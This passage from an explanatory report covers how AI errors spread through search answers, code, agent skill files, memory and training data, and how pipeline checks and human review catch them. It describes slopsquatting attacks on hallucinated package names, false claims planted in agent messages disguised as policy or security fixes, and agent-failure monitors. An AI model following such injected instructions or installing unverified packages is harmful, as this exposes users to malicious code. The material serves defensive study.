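| Result | Gemini 2, 158 searches | Gemini 3, same 158 | Gemini 3, 1,609 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
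| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% | 9% |

The Times article says that 37% and later 56% of correct answers were "ungrounded", but those are shares of all answers. The shares of correct answers are about 42% and 60%. The figure for Gemini 3 on the larger set is 57%, so it remains true that more than half of the correct answers had a problem with their sources.

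That problem may be small, because one unsupported side remark was enough for an Overview to fail, even if the cited page supported the main answer. The sources supported 67% of individual claims, so Search Engine Journal's statement that the source "didn't support the claim" more than half the time is too strong. Oumi used one of its own models to judge support and checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate Overviews. Oumi compared each Overview only with the passages that the Overview linked to, and Gemini may have used other text.

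The study does not show how many of the wrong answers came from AI-written pages. In one example, Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview linked to a Facebook post without the date, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the error may have come from a source. In another example, Google said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into a hall of fame, but linked to a page that correctly listed him as a member. Gemini made that error while using an accurate source.

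Retrieval probably removes more errors than it introduces. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone, and the company said AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results. But an answer can add claims that its sources don't support, and these can start new errors if someone copies the answer and its citations to another page.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, stores AI output permanently. Search Engine Journal reports that it opened in October 2025 with 885,279 articles generated or rewritten by xAI's model Grok, some of them copied from Wikipedia. Its entry on the singer Feist said her father died in May 2021 but cited a 2017 article. By mid-February 2026, Grokipedia had lost most of its visibility in Google's results, so fewer readers find such errors through search.

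### Package names that don't exist

Errors in code can last for years too. When a model generates the name of a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it, an attack called slopsquatting. Anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

In 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published the standard measurement of how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

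The gap between the strongest commercial and open models has since closed. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial ones. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across its models, and a very small Qwen model invented 63.1% of the packages it recommended for Rust.

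These rates depend on what researchers count as an invented package. The Python average would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with the language as invented. Earlier versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* wrongly counted some correct Python imports as inventions, because the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that contains it. Fixing this and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

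The corrected study lists 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all five. Of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, only 25 were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

The list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Only one of the 104 published names was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. But the test was small and could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

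Attempts to install a package with a made-up name fail, exposing the error, until someone registers that name. The installation then succeeds, so a harmless mistake in stored code can become a dangerous instruction without anyone editing the code.

Models can keep suggesting a malicious package's name after a registry has removed the package. The study found at least 23 such names. Because these packages had once existed, the models may have learned their names from real pages instead of inventing them.

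### One invented name in 237 repositories

The clearest case of an unplanted error spreading through stored files involves a package name, react-codeshift. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding the name in 237 code repositories on GitHub, although no such package had ever existed. It appeared in "agent skills", files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. These files told agents to install the package.

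Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, traced the name to a single set of changes that added 47 AI-written skills. Its researchers think a model combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People then copied the files into other projects, and someone translated them into Japanese, apparently without checking that the package existed.

On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could, and downloads began. Eriksen says some came from agents trying to follow the instructions. Automated scanners also download new packages, so the number of downloads would not measure how many agents tried. Many of the 237 copies may never have been used. Aikido has a commercial interest in such discoveries, but anyone could search the public repositories for the name.

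Agents read skill files as instructions, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments, false claims spread furthest when they were placed in instructions. Developers share these files, so the same false instruction can mislead agents that never communicate with each other.

### Errors in an agent's memory

A skill file is a kind of memory written by someone else, but agents also save their own work, which can make a mistake harder to correct. Zidi Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task resembles a saved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the saved output. This is useful if the saved output was right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may save the result as another example to follow.

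A saved mistake can also produce new ones, as the misread revenue did within the pipeline. If the company's next filing reports revenue of €490 million, an agent that relies on its note of €408 million will calculate growth of 20% instead of 2%. The new filing will usually include last year's revenue for comparison, but the agent could notice the conflict only if it looks there instead of in its notes.

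Memory can make errors more serious without increasing their average number. For example, an agent might need the same revenue figure for twelve reports and misread the filing 5% of the time. If it rereads the filing for each report, it gets 0.6 reports wrong on average, with a 46% chance of at least one error. If it reads the filing once and reuses its note, the average is still 0.6, but there is a 5% chance that all twelve reports are wrong and a 95% chance that all are right. Comparing the reports would not reveal the error in the second case, because they would all contain the same figure.

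Copies can also accumulate inside the memory. Suppose it starts with two notes, one giving the right revenue and one giving the wrong revenue. In each session, the agent picks a note at random, uses its figure and saves the result as a new note. After ten sessions there are twelve notes, and the number of wrong ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 11, so the chance that at least nine are wrong is 27%. The right figure has the same chance of dominating, and the outcome depends mainly on which notes the agent happens to pick in the first few sessions. Trusting the majority of the notes would therefore be unreliable, because the ten added notes are all copied from the original two.

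Real agents don't choose notes at random and may prefer recent or similar ones, which could favour either figure. Outsiders can't search private memories the way Eriksen searched GitHub, so errors there can go unnoticed for longer.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Published AI text can eventually become training data. This possibility became known in 2024, mainly through a study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, one passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

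Rare material is the first to go. Suppose one page in a collection of N pages mentions a particular fact, and a model generates N new pages with the same frequencies as the old ones. The chance that none of the new pages mentions the fact is

(1 − 1/N)^N

which is about 37% for any large N. If the next model learns only from the new pages, the fact cannot return.

But developers can keep old pages when new ones appear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They analysed a simple statistical model in which the error can be calculated exactly. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data is added to everything that came before, the error after t generations is the first generation's error multiplied by

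1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, error has grown tenfold if new data replaces the old, but only by a factor of 1.55 if the data accumulates. Experiments with small language models and with models that generate molecules and images showed the same contrast.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their result is compatible with the previous one, because error can stay within a limit over many generations and still be higher than it would have been with only real data.

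In 2026, Search Engine Journal still describes model collapse as a real but slow problem. The strongest models now invent packages about as often as the best commercial models of 2024 did, so the package measurements show no general decline. This is weak evidence about collapse, because developers have also changed their data and training methods.

### Losing variety and keeping a falsehood

Model collapse is a loss of variety, which is different from the survival of one false claim. Suppose 100 pages state the company's revenue, with 90 giving €480 million and 10 giving €408 million. A model then writes 100 new pages, choosing between the figures at random in the same proportions, and the process repeats.

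If each set of pages replaces the one before, one of the two figures will eventually disappear by chance. There is a 90% chance that the wrong figure disappears and a 10% chance that the right one does. This would take about 65 generations on average, far more than language models have gone through so far.

If developers keep all the old pages, the collection stays varied, but the ten original false pages also remain. The wrong figure's share stays close to 10%, typically drifting by about 2.4 percentage points in the long run. Keeping real data can therefore prevent collapse without removing a falsehood.

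Real models don't copy claims in exact proportion to their frequency. A model that always gave the most common revenue figure would eliminate the error in one generation, but if sixty of the hundred pages were wrong, it would spread the error to every page just as quickly. A story like the "Perspective" update is at particular risk because there may be many false pages about it and no accurate ones until someone notices.

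On average, any two models shared only 22% of the package names that either invented, but all five had 104 invented names in common. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, some of which call a package by an informal name, or may have applied a common naming pattern too widely. In either case, changing one company's post-training would not remove the shared names from other companies' models.

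## Checks that can stop an error, and what they cost

Stopping a false claim before another system uses it is much easier than removing it from models that have already learned it. In the company-report pipeline, checking the figure once against the annual filing at the first handoff would show that revenue was €480 million, not €408 million.

A pipeline can compare claims with a source, record where each claim came from, or pass on how uncertain each claim is. It can also block a message that contains a contradicted claim, or have several agents do the same work separately and compare their answers. All of these checks take time and computation, and some also remove true claims by mistake.

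### Comparing a claim with a source

The comparison that needs the least computation is number matching. A program looks in the filing for each number from the research agent's message. It finds the operating profit of €48 million but not the revenue of €408 million, so it flags the revenue. This needs no language model and takes almost no time. But the program would miss the error if "408" appeared elsewhere in the filing. It might also flag a correct margin, because companies don't always print that ratio.

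Checking a claim written in words requires a program that can compare meanings. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies one text as supporting another, contradicting it or doing neither. Given the filing's line on revenue, the model should classify "revenue was €408 million" as a contradiction.

Xie and colleagues tested several judges on claims that came mainly from their agents' logs. DeBERTa-v3-small, the NLI model they use in their own system, judged 71.2% of the claims correctly and accepted 2.3% of those that the evidence did not support. GPT-4o-mini judged 78.8% correctly but accepted 20.5% of the unsupported claims, which makes it worse at stopping errors. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, so they are rough.

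### Whether early checks beat late ones

Singh and Pawar tested when a comparison helps most. They ran their four-agent financial pipeline with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. Every check used the same kind of number-matching program, which they call a "RAG" gate although it uses no model and retrieves no documents.

| | No checks | One check at the end | Checks at three handoffs |
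|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude from the 42-point gap between early and late checking that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but the checks differed in more than timing. The early checks had three chances to catch each error and passed the next agent a replacement value. The end check had one chance and could only flag errors, because no agent came after it. Since it could not change the report, its 2.3-point advantage over no checks (8 errors out of 346) is probably chance variation between runs.

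An end check that could send the report back might have done far better, because number matching still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text in the study's other experiment. The comparison shows that a check must be able to change something, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to timing.

Checking early still has advantages. Number matching flagged 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's original figures, well above 67.1%. An early correction is also smaller because no other agent has built on the false figure yet. For the same reason, Singh and Pawar recommend checking a claim before an agent writes it to memory.

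The checks added little overhead in both cases. The three handoff checks together added about 0.9 seconds to a pipeline in which each agent took three to five seconds.

Singh and Pawar advise developers with limited resources to add the first check before the others, because it flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged only 76.9%. But flagging an error did not always remove it. After the first check, 70.2% of the planted numbers were still in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% without checks. After the second, 24.6% were in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. The analyst may have repeated some of the numbers only to say they were wrong. The second warning may have caused much of the reduction in the writer's text, but the study did not test this by running the pipeline with the first check alone.

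In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the report ended up with a gap where the wrong number had been, rather than the right number. With checks, 54.0% of errors were counted as corrected, compared with 26.6% without them, so the checks added about 27 percentage points.

The quality ratings are weak evidence that early checking made reports worse. Reports with early checking scored 0.23 lower than those with no checks, but the ratings of the two sets of reports that no check could alter differed by 0.28. The rater also judged consistency without access to the facts, so it could give a high mark to a fluent report built on a false figure.

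### Recording where a claim came from

A provenance record makes checks and corrections easier, although it does not check anything by itself. Suppose the 11.8% margin has a note saying that the analyst divided €48 million by €408 million, and the revenue has a note giving a page of the filing. An editor agent with access to the filing can then trace the margin back to a line in it. If the agent corrects the revenue, the record also shows that the margin and the claim about profitability have to change.

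Xie and colleagues built a "governance layer" around such a record. It intercepts every message between agents without changing the agents or the links between them. GPT-4o-mini first splits each message into atomic claims. The NLI model then compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed, and labels it green if they support it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.

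In the company-report pipeline, the layer would start with no confirmed claim about revenue, so it would mark €408 million yellow. The developer chooses one of three modes for handling yellow claims. "Speed" passes them on with a tag marking them as uncertain. "Balanced" verifies them only when they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions, so it could let the research agent's figure through. "Strict" verifies every yellow claim by searching a knowledge base and using GPT-4o-mini to assess the evidence. If the knowledge base contains the filing, the revenue claim should turn red. If not, the claim stays yellow and moves on with its tag.

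### Blocking a claim and sending it back

A red claim stops the whole message. The layer sends the message back to the sender with the rejected claim, the evidence against it and an instruction to rewrite. If the sender keeps failing, the layer eventually drops the red claim and delivers the rest, so that one disagreement can't hold up the pipeline forever.

To test the layer, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into groups of agents built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They worded the claim in three ways: as a bare statement, as company policy or something similar, and as an urgent security fix. "Infection control" is the share of runs in which the false claim did not reach the final product. A "safe completion" also requires the final product to be usable. The table compares the layer's three modes with self-reflection, where each agent reviews its own message before sending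 it, and with AGrail, a guardrail that replaces whole messages it flags as unsafe.

| Method | Infection control | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

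AGrail's results show why infection control alone can mislead. A system that delivers nothing useful also delivers no false claims.

The token figures are averages over successful runs only, which makes self-reflection look more efficient than it is. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, self-reflection would use about 40,000 tokens for each usable result, and Speed about 24,000. Moving from Speed to Strict takes more than 700,000 extra tokens for each additional safe completion. That may be worthwhile for an audited set of accounts but not for an internal summary.

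Infection control was also weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. On LangGraph, Speed's rate was only 58.3% when the claim looked like company policy. When it looked like a security fix, the rate was 76.7% for all three modes, even though Strict used well over twice as many tokens as Speed. Modes with more verification sometimes did worse. On general-knowledge questions, Speed kept the claim out in 92.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for Balanced and 89.4% for Strict.

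Most of the layer's benefit came from stopping claims falsely presented as authoritative, since bare claims rarely reached the final product. Even in MetaGPT, where bare claims succeeded most often, they failed about 79% of the time with no defence, and the three modes raised that failure rate to between 96% and 100%. An ordinary hallucination probably has less authority than a supposed company policy, so the layer may help much less against ordinary hallucinations than it did on average. The researchers also built the knowledge base themselves, and a real one may not contain the evidence the layer needs.

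Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. Infection control in this test was 2.2% with no defence and 3.1% with detection but no blocking or rollback. The detection-only version made almost no difference, like the end check in the financial pipeline, but used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended system. When the layer did not split messages into atomic claims, infection control was 40.0%, with large differences between runs.

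### Combining several warning signs

A single contradiction is enough to stop a message in the governance layer. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) presents CHARM, which instead combines several weaker signals. CHARM monitors an agent through five stages: interpreting a question, retrieving documents, reasoning, using tools and writing an answer.

Three monitors each produce a score between 0 and 1. A fact verifier uses an NLI model to compare each stage's output with the retrieved evidence. A consistency tracker measures how far the meaning has drifted from stage to stage. A confidence monitor looks for sudden rises in the model's confidence. The fourth component, a trigger, combines the scores:

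p = 0.4 × verifier + 0.4 × consistency + 0.2 × confidence

It stops the run if p is at least 0.55, so no monitor can stop a run alone. This should reduce false alarms but could let the misread revenue through. Suppose the verifier detects that €408 million contradicts the filing and gives the maximum score of 1, which adds 0.4 to p. The consistency tracker might add nothing, because "revenue was €408 million" means almost the same as "revenue was €480 million". The run would then stop only if the confidence monitor scored at least 0.75.

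After stopping a run, CHARM tries one of four repairs.

| Repair | Success rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search again with a new query | 88.4% | 320 milliseconds |
| Verify when confidence is low | 74.1% | 38 milliseconds per stage |
| Ask a separate verification agent | 95.2% | Twice the computation |
| Return to the last clean stage and rerun | 91.7% | 1.8 times the work |

In tests with 1,500 planted errors, CHARM detected 89.4% within one stage of their entry and reduced wrong final answers by 82.1%. It wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean runs. The monitors added an average of 215 milliseconds per stage, not counting the main model's own time. Asking the model to review its final answer did not help identify runs with errors, because the model flagged 12.8% of the runs with planted errors and 14.5% of the clean ones.

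CHARM did worse in harder conditions. When Mishra added three misleading documents that closely resembled the right one, the detection rate on one set of questions fell from 91.2% to 84.1%, and the false alarm rate rose to 7.8%. In a separate test of 50 runs that had failed without any planted error, CHARM flagged 38, or 76%. The other 12 went wrong only when the agent wrote its final answer, after the monitors' last useful comparison.

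These 50 runs are better evidence about real hallucinations than the 1,500 planted ones, but they are few and come from one set of questions. Mishra also tuned CHARM's thresholds on part of each main dataset, so other kinds of documents may need new settings. The reported false alarm rate also calls for some caution, because Mishra reports using 500 clean runs but lists groups that add up to 600.

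### Passing uncertainty on

When a poor scan leaves the research agent unsure which of two revenue figures is right, the agent could send one with a note that the figure has a 50% chance of being wrong.

*PropUQ-MAS*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), offers a formula for carrying such doubt from agent to agent. Let u be the chance that an agent makes an error of its own. For each earlier agent whose output it reads, let r_p be the chance that the output is wrong, and α_p the chance that the agent accepts it if so. The chance that the agent's own output is wrong is then

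r = 1 − (1 − u) × ∏_p (1 − α_p r_p)

The output is right only if the agent makes no error of its own and accepts none from anyone else. If every agent accepts everything, the formula gives the same result for a chain as the clean-run formula. For the revenue example, let the analyst agent have a 2% chance of making an arithmetic error and a 95% chance of accepting a wrong figure. Its margin then has a

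1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) = 49%

chance of being wrong. The analyst may be almost certain of its division, but the doubt about the scan stays attached to the result.

Liu and colleagues give a real example. Three agents worked out how many hours each of four painters had spent on a job, and two of the agents wrongly divided each painter's hours by four. A fourth agent followed those two. Its answer had a 10% chance of being wrong when judged on its own, but the formula raised this to 46.9% because the agent had accepted the two wrong answers.

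A serious weakness of the formula is that the messages an agent reads can raise the calculated chance of error but never lower it. If two agents independently read the scan and both report €480 million, the figure should become more credible, but the formula rates it as more likely to be wrong. The formula also treats errors from different messages as independent. If three messages copy one figure that has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the reader accepts them all, the formula gives a 66% chance of error, although the real chance is still 30%.

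Even so, the scores helped to identify wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested small open models on mathematics, medicine and programming questions, and measured how often a wrong output received a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Chance would give 50%. For Qwen3-8B answering medical questions in a chain, using the formula instead of the last agent's stated confidence raised the rate from 60% to 79%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, the rate rose only from 47% to 50%. Agents also reported how much they had relied on an earlier message. When that message was wrong, agents that reported the least reliance repeated its error 5% of the time, compared with 97% for those that reported the most.

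These experiments measured how well the scores ranked errors. They did not test whether agents that received the scores would make fewer mistakes.

Any such system also needs a reasonable confidence estimate to start from. An agent's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make the confidence useful. A research agent that gets 95% of figures right and attaches "95%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but that number doesn't help identify which figures are wrong.

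Combining calibrated estimates can also produce a badly wrong one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a simple example. Two steps each succeed half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% confidence in each. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the real chance is 50%. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

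P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the research agent and the analyst are each right 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is 81% if their errors are independent and 85.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Over many steps this gap can become large, and the correlations between pairs of steps are no longer enough to calculate the chance that every step is right.

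Lin and colleagues also measured agents' stated confidence in runs of up to 50 steps with four models. It did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging confidence over the whole run hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, where a mistake may be hardest to undo.

UProp and SAUP (both 2025) model how uncertainty builds up within a single agent's work, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes them as the first frameworks to do so. A more ambitious proposal is for every component to report a full probability distribution and for a coordinating layer to combine them. Lin and colleagues found no agent system that does this among the 120 papers at the core of their survey.

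A single confidence score also can't show what the research agent should do next. The agent might be 50% confident because the scan is unreadable, in which case it needs a better copy, or because the user hasn't said whether "revenue" should include a business the company has sold, in which case it needs to ask.

### Comparing independent attempts

Two agents could also read the filing separately and compare their figures before either sends one to the analyst. Suppose each misreads the revenue 5% of the time, independently, and two wrong readings match one time in ten. The chance that the agents agree on a wrong figure is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.025%. They would disagree about 10% of the time, so this check requires a second reading of every figure and a third look at about one in ten.

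Most of this benefit disappears if the errors have a common cause. If half of the misreadings come from a smudge that misleads both agents in the same way, they will still agree on a wrong figure about 2.5% of the time. That is half the original error rate, compared with one two-hundredth of it if the errors were independent.

The comparison also has to happen before the error spreads. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods Mishra compared with CHARM, generates several answers and looks for inconsistencies. It found 24.3% of the planted errors when applied only to final answers, which can all rest on the same false premise. Voting on small steps, as in the million-move puzzle, compares attempts before the next step begins.

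### How false alarms add up

Checking every claim gives a checker many chances to reject something true. If it wrongly flags each true claim with probability f, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm among N true claims is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| False alarms per true claim | 10 claims | 100 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
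| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The clean-run formula also applies to the checker's false alarms. If the system checks the same 100 claims at each of three handoffs, and the results are independent, a 1% false alarm rate gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

Whether users can trust an alarm also depends on how many claims are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker catches 80% of false claims and flags 2% of true ones. It will raise 16 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove more true claims than false ones from the report. This could still be worthwhile if one false revenue figure does more damage than several missing facts.

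As the research agent makes fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged checker's alarms are false. If only 5 claims in 1,000 are false, the checker raises 4 correct alarms and still about 20 false ones. A developer who upgrades the agent may therefore need to raise the checker's threshold for flagging a claim as an error.

Singh and Pawar found that only one of the 266 interventions by their checks was a false alarm. This is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of true numbers that were wrongly flagged. It is low partly because every question contained two or three planted errors. If only one question in twenty had contained errors, the checks would have raised about 13 correct alarms and, on average, still about one false alarm, so about one alarm in 14 would have been wrong.

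Mishra reports that CHARM wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean runs. If 5% of all runs contain a spreading error, CHARM would correctly flag about 45 runs in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 50. Over 20 clean runs, it would have about a 66% chance of stopping at least one.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. A second look at the filing takes a little time, while deleting the claim loses a fact. Returning the claim to an agent for rewriting can turn a true claim into a false one, like the "overcorrected" claims in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. A sensible design would use quick checks to decide which claims need a slower second look, and block a claim only if the second look also flags it.

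### What a checker cannot catch

A checker can miss an error when it relies on the same faulty input as the system it checks. If the research agent and the checker both read the filing through software that turns "480" into "408", the checker will confirm the wrong revenue every time. Using a different model as the checker would not help, because it would receive the same faulty text. To catch the error, the checker would need another source for the number, such as the original page image or the sum of revenues from each part of the business.

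Models can also make the same error without reading the same document. CHARM's separate verification agent gets only the original question and the disputed claim, and it searches its own copy of Wikipedia. These are good precautions, but the verification agent runs on GPT-4o-mini and the main agent runs on GPT-4o. Both are OpenAI models, and models from the same company tend to make more similar mistakes than models from different companies.

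Some claims have no available reference to check them against. For example, the writer agent might add that profitability rose because customers accepted higher prices. If the filing gives no reason for the change, a checker can report only that it found no support. Forecasts, unpublished figures and many statements that something never happened have the same problem.

A checker can catch errors only in claims it can look up. If those claims contain 60% of a report's errors, even a perfect checker misses the other 40%. The system can block all claims the checker can't look up, which also removes true ones, or let them through tagged as unverified, though the next agent may drop the tag when it rewrites the text.

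A check can fail when the source it relies on is wrong. A checker that searches the web might have confirmed the "Perspective" update or the existence of bixonimania, because for a while the only pages about them were false. Checking package names against a registry has a similar weakness once an attacker has registered a hallucinated name.

A mistake in a system's own record of confirmed claims could be worse, because the system would check later messages against it. Suppose the governance layer wrongly confirmed revenue of €408 million. If another agent later read the filing correctly and reported €480 million, the layer would label that figure red because it contradicts a confirmed claim, and send it back for correction.

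## Human oversight, standards and responsibility

If the governance layer wrongly confirms revenue of €408 million, somebody has to open the filing and overrule the confirmation. In many pipelines, the only person who could do this is the recipient of the finished report. By then the text is fluent and consistent, and an editor agent has approved it.

### What a reviewer notices

People notice AI errors much more readily when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent wrote correct code, code that failed a set of checks, or code that passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the failing code but often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident. They had looked for problems, but either relied on generic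 checks that produced no useful evidence or misread the evidence they found.

The false revenue figure is a silent defect too, because nothing in the report stops working when the figure is wrong. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that they stopped checking once the AI was doing a good job. Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. If these reactions are common, a pipeline that rarely fails will get the least careful review.

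*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and sources help people judge when to rely on an AI's answers. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult questions after seeing answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was wrong on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

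The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last is a calculation of how often people would be right if they behaved the same way but Theta were right 95% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would be right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 75% |
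| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 71% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 77% |

People who saw no explanation or sources agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed, so the 78.2% figure does not measure trust in AI alone, and the differences between rows are more informative.

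Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. People rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources without explanations, but they still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. With an accurate model, people would get the most answers right overall by seeing both sources and explanations, although this calculation is optimistic if people check less when errors are rare. A company that wants useful answers may therefore need a different display from a reviewer who has to catch the remaining errors. The reviewer might do better to see the source before the explanation, but the experiment did not test that order.

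Participants clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they could. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result is weak evidence about citations to pages like those that described the invented Google update. Sources raised participants' average confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation did so by giving population figures that put Brazil's share at about half. This result is less certain because only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained such contradictions. The effect is also unlikely to protect readers of the company report, which contains no contradiction for them to notice.

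Evidence on confidence labels is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises laboratory studies in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance and highlighting helped people catch errors. It also describes experiments in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Reviewing the final text or selected handoffs

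Reviewers can miss errors even when they can see every step of the agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, a system whose agents use a web browser and display each action. In the first study, participants asked the system how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and in 10 of 12 attempts the participant and the agent together reached a wrong answer. In a food-ordering task, one participant believed a log that listed three items in the shopping cart when there were two.

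The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. People who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's "reasonable" process. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a full record of the work can reassure people without helping them judge it.

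Reviewing a few selected handoffs is a compromise. No one seems to have tested directly whether people catch more errors this way than by reading the final text, but a rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. A reviewer with time to check only one point in the company-report pipeline could check the research agent's raw figures, which contain only that agent's errors, or the final report, which may contain errors from any agent. If people's performance fell as GPT-4o's did in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, from 72% to 51%, checking the raw figures would catch more errors whenever the research agent caused more than about 71% (51/72) of all errors.

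Errors seem to enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who checked the right handoff could often have found that evidence.

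Some part of the system flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample includes only failed runs, so it would miss most runs in which correction worked. The results also depend on annotation done entirely by a language model, Anthropic's Claude. In 37 of the 88 runs that could be compared with human labels, Claude placed the error's origin earlier than the step the human annotators had called decisive, though the two labels answer slightly different questions.

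Automatic monitors could help people choose which runs to review. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested one that measures how far a model's internal activity departs from its activity in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful customer-service run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time, where chance gives 50%. For failures without a tool error, the figure was 62%. Asking a language model whether the run had succeeded was useless, because the model called 99% of runs failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to rank runs for review, not to replace it.

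A human reviewer with a few minutes for the company report would probably do best to check the main figures at the first handoff. Other good times to check are just before an agent saves a claim to memory or takes an irreversible action. Each time, the reviewer needs the source, as an editor agent does.

### Unknown consumers and recalls

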